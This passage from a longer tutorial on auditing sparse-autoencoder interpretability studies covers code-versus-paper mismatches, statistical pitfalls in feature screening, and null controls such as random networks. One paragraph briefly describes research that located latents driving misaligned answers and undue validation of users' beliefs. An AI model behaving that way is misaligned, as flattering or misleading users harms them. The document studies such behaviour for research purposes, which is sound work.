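$$U_A = \frac{\sum_n \|x_n - \hat x_n\|^2}{\sum_n \|x_n - \mu\|^2}, \qquad U_B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{\|x_n - \hat x_n\|^2}{\|x_n - \mu\|^2}$$

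$U_A$, the conventional definition, divides the total squared error by the total squared distance from the mean. $U_B$, the version in SAEBench, computes this ratio for each activation and then averages the ratios, which gives more weight to activations close to the mean. Suppose two activations have squared distances of 10 and 90 from the mean and squared errors of 5 and 9. The unexplained share is 14/100 = 14% under $U_A$ and the average of 50% and 10%, or 30%, under $U_B$, so the same reconstruction explains 86% of the variance under the first definition and 70% under the second.

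After Heimersheim subtracted the mean and used $U_A$ for both methods, k-means explained 72 to 87% of the variance. Basic SAEs did about as well, and better ones often exceeded 90%. He edited the post to credit the readers who had found the errors, and concluded that the result was "neither evidence in favour of SAEs nor against".

Heimersheim saw $U_B$ as an alternative definition rather than a bug, although he found it harder to justify. When he compared SAEs with each other, the two definitions gave roughly proportional results, so either would do as long as everyone used the same one. Anyone who checked his code or SAEBench's separately might have accepted either definition. The problem only appeared when someone compared numbers from the two.

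### An equation-to-code table

To find such mismatches, the auditor can make a table that pairs each part of each equation with the line of code that computes it. A symbol needs a separate row for every place where it appears. A table with a single row for $k_e$ would have missed the ROME error, because the code does compute the averaged key and does use it in two of the four places. With a row for each appearance, the error stands out:

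| Place in the published update | Key in the paper | Key in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Difference $v_e - W_0 k_e$ | Averaged | Plain |
| Vector $u$ in the numerator | Averaged | Averaged |
| Vector $u$ in the denominator | Averaged | Averaged |
| Key multiplied by $u^T$ in the denominator | Averaged | Plain |

The auditor should also start from the code and look for the sentence in the paper that describes each step. Otherwise she will miss any step that the paper leaves out. For example, a line that drops the first token of each text, or rescales the activations before they enter the SAE, may not correspond to any equation in the paper.

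Settings belong in the table too. Wang, Meng and colleagues found a paper that gives a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ while its code uses $10^{-3}$. AI agents in their study flagged 238 contradictions of various kinds, though no human has validated that list. A configuration file or a command may override a default value in the code, so printing the value during the run is safer than relying on the default.

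A correction can also contain a mismatch, as in the README file of the corrected ROME code. The copy on the software index Ecosyste.ms gives a formula for the original code with the plain key in both places in the denominator. That denominator would again be a squared length, so it could not approach zero just because the two keys differ. The original code instead matches the formula in the paper by Gupta and colleagues.

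When a paper's code and text disagree, the published numbers come from the code. Wang, Meng and colleagues follow the paper in such cases and record the conflict. An auditor learns more by running both versions. If the results agree, the authors may only need to correct the text. If they don't, the evidence for the claim comes from a method the paper doesn't describe.

### Tests with a known answer

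An auditor can miss discrepancies in a line-by-line comparison, so it helps to add tests whose correct results she knows in advance, often from the mathematics. For example, the published ROME update should satisfy $\hat W k_e = v_e$. A short test that multiplies the edited matrix by the averaged key and compares the result with $v_e$ would have failed on the original code. The test needs to use the averaged key because the original code would have passed with the plain key.

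For explained variance, a reconstruction that always returns the mean should score exactly 0%. Heimersheim's first calculation would have failed this test, since his figures for layer 4 imply that returning the mean would have scored about 30%. But the test cannot distinguish $U_A$ from $U_B$, because both give 0% for the mean and 100% for a perfect reconstruction. To tell them apart, the auditor needs a case with uneven errors, such as the two-activation example above.

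Strict tests are needed to catch small differences in standard components. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Almost four months later, OpenAI added a notice to the project's README. The team had run the GPT-2 models with an optimised version of GELU, the function that computes a neuron's output, instead of the original. The models behaved almost the same, but the activations used for the descriptions were wrong. In GPT-2 small, the median error was 0.009, and one activation in a thousand was off by more than 0.17. OpenAI did not report in the notice how much this changed the descriptions or their scores.

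Several versions of GELU are in common use. For an input of 1, the exact function gives 0.8413, the approximation in the original GPT-2 gives 0.8412, and one that takes less compute gives 0.8458. A tolerance of 1% would accept all three, so the auditor should require a near-exact match, as with any step that involves no randomness.

### Planting a feature

The auditor can test a whole pipeline by planting a feature. She runs the model on two copies of each of 500 texts. In one copy, she adds $3d$ to the activation after layer 12 at the seventh token, where $d$ is the direction of a latent she has chosen, scaled to length 1. Then she runs the screening as if the two copies were the two sides of a real contrast.

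Everything except the planted feature is identical, so she knows what the averages should be. After layer 12, the difference along $d$ should be 3 at the seventh token and zero at every other token. After earlier layers, it should be zero at every token. If the difference of 3 appears at the eighth token, the code is off by one. If the ranking uses the right activations and SAE, the chosen latent should be near the top. Reversing the subtraction would put it near the bottom.

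If she plants the feature with the same indexing code that the pipeline uses to read activations, any indexing error will affect both steps and the test will still pass. She should plant it another way, for example by adding $3d$ to the bias (a constant that the layer adds to its output) in the weights of layer 12. This shifts the output at every token, so it tests the layer number but not the token position.

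A planted feature tests only whether the analysis code works. It cannot show whether the real texts differ in length or topic as well as in the concept, or whether the highest-scoring latent is labeled correctly.

### Checking that an intervention intervenes

Most interventions use hooks, functions that a software library calls whenever a chosen part of the model runs. A hook can read that part's output or replace it. In PyTorch, the library used for most of this work, a hook that changes a copy of the output but doesn't return it has no effect, and the program gives no warning. It then looks as if removing the feature made no difference to the model.

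A few quick tests can show whether a hook is working incorrectly. Writing an activation back unchanged should leave the model's output exactly the same, while setting a whole layer's output to zero should change the model's output drastically. Changing the activation at one token should never affect predictions at earlier tokens, because these models compute each prediction from only the current and earlier tokens. After the auditor removes the hook, the original output should return. If it doesn't, a hook from an earlier experiment may still be active and may have affected every result since.

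An intervention can pass these tests and still work only in part. Evan Lloyd uses ROME as an example in a forum discussion of hooks. The key that ROME needs is the result of a multiplication inside the MLP. In Llama, no separate module outputs this result, so researchers can read it only because the next module happens to receive it as input. Changing the value is harder than reading it, because the new value has to reach every part of the model that uses it. If a hook misses one of those parts, the model will still respond, but the measured effect may be wrong. The auditor can check for this by listing every place in the model's code that uses the value.

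### Writing the method again from the paper

In the most demanding check, an auditor rewrites the analysis using only the paper. The auditor should not look at the original code first, because it is hard to read someone's code without adopting their assumptions. The auditor then runs both programs on the same small input and compares their intermediate and final results.

If the results differ, she can replace the parts of her program with the original ones, one at a time. Engels found the problem with the mean this way. When he used Heimersheim's function for the explained variance, his result rose from 60% to 72%. This was still below Heimersheim's figure, so there were other differences, which would have gone unexplained if he had stopped at the first error.

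Rewriting code takes far more work than the other checks, and a large screening may take too much work to rewrite in full. The best candidates are short pieces of code that every result depends on, such as the formula for a score or an update. Agreement between two versions is good evidence that the code follows the paper, though both programmers may have misread the same ambiguous sentence. Agreement isn't evidence that the method was sensible, because two correct programs that each pick the best of 10,000 latents on 40 texts will pick the same latent even if it won by luck.

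## Checking the statistics of feature screening

Suppose an analyst scores 10,000 latents on 40 texts, half of which express the concept she is studying, and none of the latents responds to that concept. She compares the two groups of texts using Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference between a latent's average scores in the two groups by the typical spread within a group. By convention, a $d$ of 0.8 counts as large. If the latents vary independently, the largest $d$ among the 10,000 will typically be about 1.4 by chance, even if her code is correct.

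### How chance fills a list of hits

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the latent does not really differ between the two sides. An analyst who accepts every latent with a p-value below 0.01 will therefore accept about 1% of the latents that do not really differ, which is a lot when nearly all the latents are of this kind.

Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, 50 of which truly differ. A test that detects 80% of those 50 at a p-value threshold of 0.01 finds 40. About 1% of the other 16,334 latents also pass, which adds about 163 false hits. The resulting list has 203 latents, and about 80% of them are false hits.

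She could then test only these 203 on fresh texts, again at 0.01. About 2 of the 163 false hits would pass again, along with 32 of the 40 true ones, so about 5% of the new list would be false.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts a well-known example of this problem from neuroscience. In a 2009 study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of spots it tested.

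### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. To keep the probability of one or more false hits at most 5%, the analyst would use a threshold of 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003, for each latent.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all findings declared. The analyst chooses a rate $q$ that she can tolerate and sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest. She then finds the largest $k$ for which

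$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and accepts the first $k$ latents. With $q$ at 5%, a latent that passes alone needs a p-value of 0.000003, as under Bonferroni. But ten latents can pass together if the tenth-smallest p-value is below 0.00003.

The table applies these rules to the example. Its numbers are averages, calculated by assuming that the 50 real differences are equally strong and that the test statistic follows a bell curve.

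| Procedure | Texts | True latents found | False latents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.01, no correction | One set | 40 | 163 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% | One set | 12 | 0.6 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | One set | 5 | 0.05 |
| Threshold of 0.01, then a re-test of the hits | Two sets | 32 | 2 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% | Two sets, pooled | 42 | 2 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | Two sets, pooled | 28 | 0.05 |

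If the analyst pools the two sets of texts and applies Benjamini-Hochberg, she finds more true latents than by re-testing. Re-testing looks better than either correction on one set, but it uses twice as many texts. The better reason to hold some texts back is to measure the effects without bias.

SAE latents are often correlated, which affects the two corrections differently. Bonferroni stays valid under any correlation but becomes stricter than necessary, because it counts 100 near-copies of a latent as 100 separate chances of error. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive correlation. A version that is valid under any correlation divides $q$ by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$, which is about 10.3 for 16,384 latents.

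Correlation also makes the result of a single screening less predictable. The false discovery rate is an average over many hypothetical repetitions of the screening. If 100 nearly identical features tend to pass by chance together, most screenings will include none of them and a few will include all 100.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to account for correlation between latents. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent that has the same correlations with the other latents but adds no information about the label. A latent passes only if it predicts the label better than its knockoff by some margin. The number of latents whose knockoffs predict better by the same margin estimates the number of false hits. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M on 4,096 movie-review sentences, and selected 129 as related to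 sentiment at a false discovery rate of 10%.

The method requires the joint distribution of the latents, which Enkhbayar approximated with a Gaussian, a doubtful fit for values that are often exactly zero. He also suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", but the method only limits the share of false positives to 10% on average, and any one list may have a higher share.

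An auditor also has to check which tests the multiple-testing correction counted. An analyst who screens 12 layers with 16,384 latents each has run 196,608 tests, even if she reports only the best layer. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in language models, states that it applies Benjamini-Hochberg within each comparison but not across its nine domains and several models, so it treats patterns across domains as descriptive only.

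The labelling stage has the same problem on a smaller scale. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether 141 latents of a model of molecular structure were interpretable. For each latent, a judge saw four text windows on which it was active and one that did not belong, and had to pick out the odd one. The released code flags 61 latents with an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, of which about 7 could be due to chance. The paper's results use a stricter threshold, equivalent to 0.001 or less per latent, at which about 0.1 latents would be expected to pass by chance.

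### Shuffling the labels

Textbook tests assume roughly bell-shaped data, and a latent that is zero on most texts is nothing like that. A permutation test avoids the assumption. The analyst shuffles the labels that mark which texts express the concept, recomputes the latent's score, and repeats this $B$ times. If $b$ of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

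With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. That is over 300 times the Bonferroni threshold, so no latent can pass, however strong its effect. The analyst would need at least 327,679 shuffles. Switching to Benjamini-Hochberg would not help, because at least 328 latents would have to beat all their shuffled scores before any could pass, and only 50 truly differ in the example. When a permutation test with Bonferroni correction finds no significant latents, an auditor should check whether it used enough shuffles for any latent to pass.

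The solution is to compare each latent's real score with the highest scores from the shuffles. In each of the 1,000 shuffles, the analyst computes the scores of all 16,384 latents but records only the highest. A latent passes at the 5% level if no more than 49 of these 1,000 maxima reach its real score. This accounts for the number of tests because each maximum is the best score that 16,384 useless latents achieved by luck.

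Shuffling the labels also handles correlation between latents well. Each shuffle reassigns the labels but keeps each text's latent activations together, so near-copies get similar scores and hardly raise the maximum. The scores need a common scale, such as Cohen's $d$, or a few latents with large activations will produce every maximum. The shuffling also has to follow the design of the data. If the texts come in matched pairs, for example, the analyst should swap labels only within pairs.

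### Choosing and measuring on the same data

When a latent passes a threshold, chance has usually inflated its measured effect, even if the effect is real. In the worked example, the measured effects of the true latents that pass at 0.01 are about 10% too large on average. A stricter threshold makes this worse because passing it takes more luck. The five true latents that pass the Bonferroni threshold look about 50% stronger than they are. An auditor should suspect this inflation when the same texts were used to rank the latents and to measure the reported effects. The auditor can correct it by measuring the effects again on texts that were not used in the selection.

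As evidence that his selection worked, Enkhbayar reports a Cohen's $d$ of 1.79 between the selected and rejected latents, but he computed it on the same statistic he had used to select them. Splitting any set of numbers at a threshold separates the high ones from the low ones. Splitting random numbers from a normal distribution at the same point would give a $d$ of about 2.7. He also concludes that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations, but a latent can miss a threshold because there are too few data.

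Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, selected associations in one set of patients and measured them in others. They trained SAEs on representations of CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, and tested 4,285 latents against 141 later diagnoses. Of the 604,185 associations tested, 4,463 passed the Bonferroni threshold of 8.28 × 10⁻⁸. They then fixed this list and retested it using Benjamini-Hochberg at 5%. The associations replicated at a rate of 69.3% among 3,667 held-out patients from the original site and 74.3% among 17,224 patients at another site.

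More results replicated in the larger group, which suggests that many of the failures came from too little data rather than from false discoveries. One latent, which the team interpreted as liver cirrhosis, had an odds ratio for later liver cancer of 2.45 in the original data, 2.55 in held-out patients from the same site, and 1.73 and 1.64 at two other sites. Since the effect did not shrink in the held-out patients, differences between hospitals or their patients explain the drop at the other sites better than selection does.

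Many feature screenings compute no p-values and keep only the top-ranked features. For their attribution list, Dupre la Tour and Mossing ranked about 2 million latents on only 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. With so few pairs, luck could easily have put some latents in the top 100. They then steered with each of these latents and compared its effect with the typical range for random latents. Because steering was a new measurement, luck in the ranking cannot carry over into that comparison.

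The size of the largest effect is less certain. Their strongest latent raised misalignment by 53%, but this is the maximum over two lists of 100, so a repeat would probably give a smaller figure. A second experiment supports the choice of latent more directly. They ranked the latents again for a different behaviour, undue validation of a user's beliefs, and the same latent came first. If the two rankings were unrelated, this would have about a one in 2 million chance of happening. The rankings could still share a bias, for example towards latents that score highly on any contrast.

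Selection can also contaminate cross-validation, in which an analyst splits the data into parts and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the rest. If she uses all the data to pick the best latents, the test parts influence the choice. She should instead repeat the selection in each round, using only the training parts.

### Prompts that resemble each other

Most formulas for p-values assume that each prompt is a separate piece of evidence. Researchers often generate prompts by filling in templates, and prompts from one template tend to produce similar activations. If $n$ prompts come from templates with $m$ prompts each, and two prompts from the same template have correlation $\rho$, the effective number of prompts is

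$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For 1,000 prompts in 10 templates with a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of prompts is 1,000/20.8, or about 48. Writing more prompts for the same templates hardly helps, since the effective number cannot exceed 50. With 100 templates of 10 prompts each, it would be about 357.

The problem is worst when all the prompts from each template fall on the same side of the contrast. A test that treats the 1,000 prompts as independent will then understate the standard error by a factor of 4.6. At a threshold of 0.01, a latent unrelated to the contrast will test as significant about 57% of the time. Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections can't fix this because the p-values they adjust are already wrong.

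Typical symptoms are extremely small p-values from a handful of templates, and hits that disappear when the auditor leaves one template out. The analyst can fix the test by averaging within each template and comparing the averages. She could also shuffle the labels of whole templates, but ten templates with five on each side allow only 252 arrangements, so the p-value cannot fall below about 0.004. She needs more templates, or a design in which every template appears on both sides so that its influence cancels out.

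Shared answers and lengths can have the same effect as shared templates. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) grouped their prompts by task, answer and length and analysed each group separately. When they pooled the groups within a task, differences between answers and lengths accounted for most of a typical probe coefficient. They also selected latents on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on another 1,755.

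Leakage occurs when similar items end up in both the training and the test data, which lets a classifier score well by recognising them. An analyst can check for leakage by keeping related items on the same side of the split and seeing whether the score drops. *VFUSE* (2026) used SAE latents of a protein-design model to predict whether a protein contributes to disease. Its AUC, the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, was 0.877 with a random split and 0.817 with related proteins kept together. The second figure is the right one for claims about unfamiliar proteins, but its uncertainty of 0.10 leaves the size of the drop unclear.

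### Rare latents and trivial effects

Many latents are active on only a few texts, and these can look perfectly selective by chance. Suppose 500 texts express a concept and 500 don't. If a latent is active on three texts at random, all three will express the concept about one time in eight. A latent has to be active on at least 20 texts, all from the same group, before an exact test can give a p-value below the Bonferroni threshold.

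An auditor can recognise that a feature is active on too few texts when removing one or two of them changes the result completely. Before testing, the analyst should set a minimum number of texts on which a feature must be active, counting both groups together so that the filter does not depend on the labels. This also reduces the number of tests.

Common latents can have the opposite problem. With 200,000 tokens on each side, a Cohen's $d$ of only 0.02 gives a p-value of about $3 \times 10^{-10}$, which easily passes a Bonferroni correction. But given one token from each side, someone using this latent to guess which came from the side with the concept would be right only 50.6% of the time. For this reason, *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), a comparison of SAE features with neurons, reports Cohen's $d$ next to its p-values.

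A screening can require a minimum effect as well as significance. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) screened 16,384 latents using Benjamini-Hochberg at a false discovery rate of 0.1%. It then kept only the significant latents that were active in at least 5% of the positive sequences and had at least 2.7 times higher odds of being active there. Such filters make the list more useful, but the 0.1% rate applies to the list before filtering.

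A large effect size does not show that a latent's label is right. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked latents by how much more active they were on written-out reasoning than on ordinary web text. They kept the top 100 for each model and layer, and the average effect size ($d$) ranged from 0.675 to 1.043. They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each latent, such as "wait", into ordinary text. This activated 45 to 90% of the latents, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

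The upper end of that range includes some weak effects. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words and classed each latent by its strongest response, which makes it more likely that a latent qualifies by chance. Excluding the weakest class ($d$ between 0.2 and 0.5) lowers the range to 29–75%. That is still far too many to call the top 100 "reasoning features" on the basis of the ranking.

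As in the OpenAI screening, a latent's rank need not match the effect of intervening on it. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Google's Gemma-2-9B completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the latent that ranked first in their screening barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after the main analysis, but it fits the general pattern. Across four model-SAE pairs, predictions from a probe got the direction of a removal's effect right in only 17 to 35% of cases, compared with 91 to 97% for predictions from the model's gradients.

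### Re-examining a published screening

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for latents that distinguish a model's failures from its successes. They gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model got 239 right and 61 wrong. They tested 24,576 latents with Holm's correction, a slightly more powerful version of Bonferroni that relaxes the threshold after each latent that passes.

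The correction is sound, and 146 latents passed. The strongest, latent 17,491, had a $d$ of 2.93 and a label about cryptographic keys. In 45 of the 300 prompts, the object that changes hands was "the keys". The model failed 42 of those prompts but only 19 of the other 255.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi noticed this themselves, and their published figures show how completely it explains the result. Latent 17,491 was active on 42 failures and 3 successes, which are exactly the counts for the prompts about keys. A simple marker for whether the prompt mentions keys would have an AUC of

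$$\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac{42}{61}-\tfrac{3}{239}\right)=0.838$$

and the reported AUC of the latent is 0.839. From the reported averages, one can also work out how active the latent was when it was active at all: about 14.9 on the failures and 14.5 on the successes. So among the prompts about keys, it says almost nothing about whether the model will fail, although three successes are too few to be sure.

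Holm's correction limits false positives due to chance across 24,576 tests. It cannot help when 45 prompts share a word on which the model happens to fail, because every latent that responds to that word will then pass. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed these prompts, only 5 latents passed and the largest $d$ fell to 1.40. Fewer latents passed partly because the smaller set contains only 19 failures, which makes the tests less powerful. They also set latent 17,491 to zero on the prompts about keys, but accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4% instead of recovering.

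They repeated the screening with five random seeds for generating the prompts, and latent 17,491 ranked first with only one of them. This is unsurprising, as the top three latents had nearly equal effects of 2.93, 2.90 and 2.89. The model had trouble with "the keys" under every seed, failing 75 to 93% of the time.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi appear to have ranked the latents on all 300 prompts before splitting the prompts for cross-validation, which could have inflated the AUC of 0.927 for the top 100 latents. The raw activations reached 0.929 without any such selection, so correcting the problem would not change their conclusion that the SAE adds no predictive power.

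### Probes that improved without new information

The errors so far arise when analysts select latents or data, but training a probe also involves selection and can create a spurious finding too. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) audits a common argument about image classifiers whose internal routing varies with the input, for example through gates that choose which part of the network processes an image. Researchers train one probe to predict whether the model's answer is correct from its confidence, and another to predict this from the confidence and the routing together. If the second does better, they often conclude that the routing contains information about errors that the outputs lack.

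Liang and colleagues tested this argument with a null control, which runs the same analysis on data where the claimed effect cannot exist. They took the real confidence and routing values from six trained models. On half of the images, they fitted a formula that gives the probability of a correct answer from confidence alone. On the other half, they replaced the real right-or-wrong results with random draws from this formula. Routing then could not help predict correctness once confidence was known, but its real relationship with the outputs stayed intact.

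A check of the screening procedure drew 100 sets of labels for each model and counted a gain when the 95% intervals for two measures of prediction error both lay above zero. A sound procedure should rarely find a gain. A probe with one hidden layer showed a gain in 308 of 600 evaluations (51.3%), while a linear probe showed none.

Most of the apparent gain from adding routing came from a confidence-only baseline that had stopped training too early. With early stopping switched on, the neural-network classifier in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, keeps the version of the probe with the best accuracy on a small validation set. But the comparison used measures such as log loss, which depend on the exact probabilities. Accuracy depends only on whether each probability falls on the right side of 50%, so a barely trained probe can score as well as a finished one. On average, the library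 kept the confidence-only probe from epoch 18 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), whereas selecting by log loss would have kept the one from epoch 56. For the probe with routing, the epochs were 37 and 42.

To confirm this, Liang and colleagues trained each probe for 100 epochs and compared two versions from the same run, one chosen by accuracy and the other by log loss. Choosing by accuracy produced 50 false gains in 120 evaluations, and choosing by log loss produced none. With a separately written probe, the counts were 83 and zero. When they replaced the routing with random noise, the counts were 80 and zero, so the false gains did not require real routing data.

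A shuffled control would not have exposed the problem reliably. In a comparison of real and shuffled routing, the probe with one hidden layer still showed a gain in 308 of 1,920 evaluations. These evaluations included richer descriptions of the outputs. Shuffling is meant to break the link between routing and labels, but it also breaks the link between routing and confidence.

The repaired comparison no longer showed false gains, but when Liang and colleagues planted a weak real signal in the routing of two models, it missed the signal in all 40 attempts. They also tried a conditional permutation test, which shuffles routing values among images in a way that roughly preserves their relationship with the outputs, and refits the probe each time. This test found the signal in 21 of 40 attempts and raised one false alarm in 40 runs without a signal. An auditor who repairs a test should therefore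 check it with a signal planted as well as with the signal removed, because a repair that prevents false gains may also leave the test unable to detect real ones.

On the real labels, the conditional test gave evidence in 12 of 176 combinations of model family, probe and output description, all in five families built on the same type of network. Eight of the 12 results persisted under two other models of how routing depends on outputs. Routing did not also beat random noise by the team's criterion in any of them. The count of 12 is not corrected for testing 176 combinations.

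## Running the analysis where there is nothing to find

When researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, any brain activity they found had to come from their analysis. A null control, like the one Liang and colleagues used on routing probes, applies the same idea to a feature analysis. The auditor runs the whole pipeline, with the same code and settings, where there is nothing to find. If the outcome looks much the same as the original result, the original result is not evidence for the claim.

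She can take the effect away in several ways:

| Control | What it removes | What it keeps | Claim it can refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between texts and concept | Activations, latents, number of tests | These latents separate the two groups of texts |
| Random directions of equal norm | The choice of direction | The size of the push | Steering along this direction has a special effect |
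| Random latents with the same firing rate | The choice of latent | How often the intervention applies | Removing this latent does specific damage |
| Permuted decoder | The pairing of each latent's activity with its direction | Firing rates, the set of directions | The texts that activate a latent reveal its effect on the output |
| Network with random weights | Everything the network learned | Architecture, texts | The method found something the network learned |

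Suppose removing a latent lowers a model's accuracy by four points. To check whether that drop is unusual, the auditor removes 200 other latents, one at a time. These should have similar firing rates, meaning they are active on a similar share of tokens, because removing a latent that is active on one token in five changes 200 times as many activations as removing one that is active on one token in a thousand. If 60 of the 200 lower accuracy by at least as much, the permutation-test p-value is (60 + 1)/(200 + 1), or about 0.30, so the drop is not unusual for latents with similar firing rates.

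An auditor can permute a decoder by shuffling the dictionary directions among the latents and leaving the encoder unchanged. Every latent is then active on the same texts as before, so its label and labelling score cannot change. This control therefore cannot check the labels themselves, but it can test whether a label predicts what steering will do. If steering with another latent's direction works just as well, the label did not explain the effect.

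### Control tasks for probes

Null controls in interpretability go back at least to 2018, when researchers found that probes could recover a surprising amount of information from randomised embeddings. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang developed an influential version called control tasks to address the worry that a probe may learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the activations.

For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. "Dog" might always get tag 7, and "run" tag 3. The tags mean nothing, so the probe can only succeed by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If one probe scores 97% on the real task and 90% on the control task, and another scores 95% and 70%, the second gives better evidence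 about the activations despite its lower accuracy on the real task.

The control has to let the probe use the shortcut that the auditor suspects. Shuffling the tags separately for every token would not reveal a probe that memorises words, because no probe can predict such tags on new text, so even that probe would score at chance.

### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends this reasoning to every kind of interpretability method. It argues mainly that an explanation is a statistical estimate. A researcher observes a network on a limited set of inputs, and her method turns those observations into a probe, a list of features or a circuit. Other inputs might have produced a different explanation, so she should report its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives.

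The paper defines an interpretability task by three choices: the questions $q$ that the explanation should answer, drawn from a distribution $\mu$; the kinds of explanation allowed; and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(\text{true answer to } q,\ \text{answer given by } e)\big]$$

A probe is scored only on how well it matches activations to labels, without any intervention on the network, so even a perfect score cannot show that the network uses the information.

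To test an explanation, the auditor applies the same method to many networks with random weights and counts how many score at least as well as the real one. The p-value formula is the same as for shuffled labels, with each random network replacing one shuffle. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

The paper tries this on the language model BERT, with probes that predict whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but the test cannot distinguish any layer's results from those of 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. A random network still passes on some information about which words a review contains, and words like "wonderful" and "awful" are presumably enough for much of the task. The test used only 1,000 sentences, though, and the trained model's advantage grew in later layers, so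 the result does not show that training added nothing.

A second experiment used the place names from an earlier study of whether language models contain a map of the world. Probes on the small model Pythia-160M predicted each place's latitude and longitude. Probes on the token embeddings, the vectors the model assigns to tokens before its first layer, already reached an $R^2$ of about 0.45 (zero means no better than guessing the average location). When the embeddings were passed through layers with random weights, $R^2$ fell to about 0.38. With the trained layers, it ended well above that, so those layers do add geographical information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

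### SAEs on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with the model before its first training step and with two copies with randomised weights, one of which kept the trained token embeddings. They trained SAEs on the activations from 100 million tokens of web text and ran automated labelling on a sample of latents (100 per SAE for the smaller models).

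In many settings, the SAEs on random networks scored about as well as those on trained networks, on both labels and reconstructions. Training SAEs for two of the models on ten times as much text gave similar results. On Pythia-1B, labels also scored about the same when the SAEs had a tiny dictionary and only four active latents, even though these SAEs reconstructed the activations far worse than the standard ones.

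The paper's first version, from January 2025, was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The current title attributes the problem to the metrics, and the text now states explicitly that SAEs may still capture things in trained transformers that random ones lack.

### Why random networks get good labels

Other interpretability researchers replied that much of the similarity comes from the labelling pipeline. Many latents in a random network respond to a single token, and "active on this token" is the easiest kind of description to write and to score. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had trained an SAE on a random version of their one-layer model and found many latents for single tokens such as "span" and "file", but they could not make much sense of the others.

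The examples that Heap and colleagues print fit this account. In the fully randomised Pythia-6.9B, the three strongest examples for one latent all contain the token "Stark": Starkville in Mississippi, a company named Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. The latent detects one token, but its automatic label suggests an abstract concept, "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

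To separate such latents from more abstract ones, they measured the entropy of the tokens on which each latent was active. A latent that is active on only one token has zero entropy, and entropy rises as activity spreads over more tokens. In the random networks, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse labels, while the trained model also had high-entropy latents with good labels. The measure is preliminary, but it shows a difference that is hidden when the labelling score is averaged over all latents.

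Single-token latents survive random weights because random layers scramble their input without destroying its structure. Write the sparse sum of directions that an SAE looks for as $x = Dz$, with the directions as the columns of $D$. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed but $z$ has not, so the same few entries are active on the same tokens. An SAE can recover these entries from the output much as it could from the input. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but in experiments on toy data and word vectors, a small random network did not destroy this sparse structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it.

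The reply answers the charge that SAEs find nothing real, since these latents do track something in the text, but it doesn't show that the labelling score is evidence of learned computation. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* raises a related problem. A description's score depends both on how interpretable the latent is and on how well the description was written and tested. The paper proposes scores that need no written description.

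### Freezing part of the SAE

Another control keeps the trained network and randomises part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs with 73,728 latents, trained on the middle of Gemma-2-2B, with three restricted versions. One has decoder directions fixed at random values. Another has a fixed random encoder, so training can change only the activation thresholds and the decoder. The third has a "soft-frozen" decoder, in which each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

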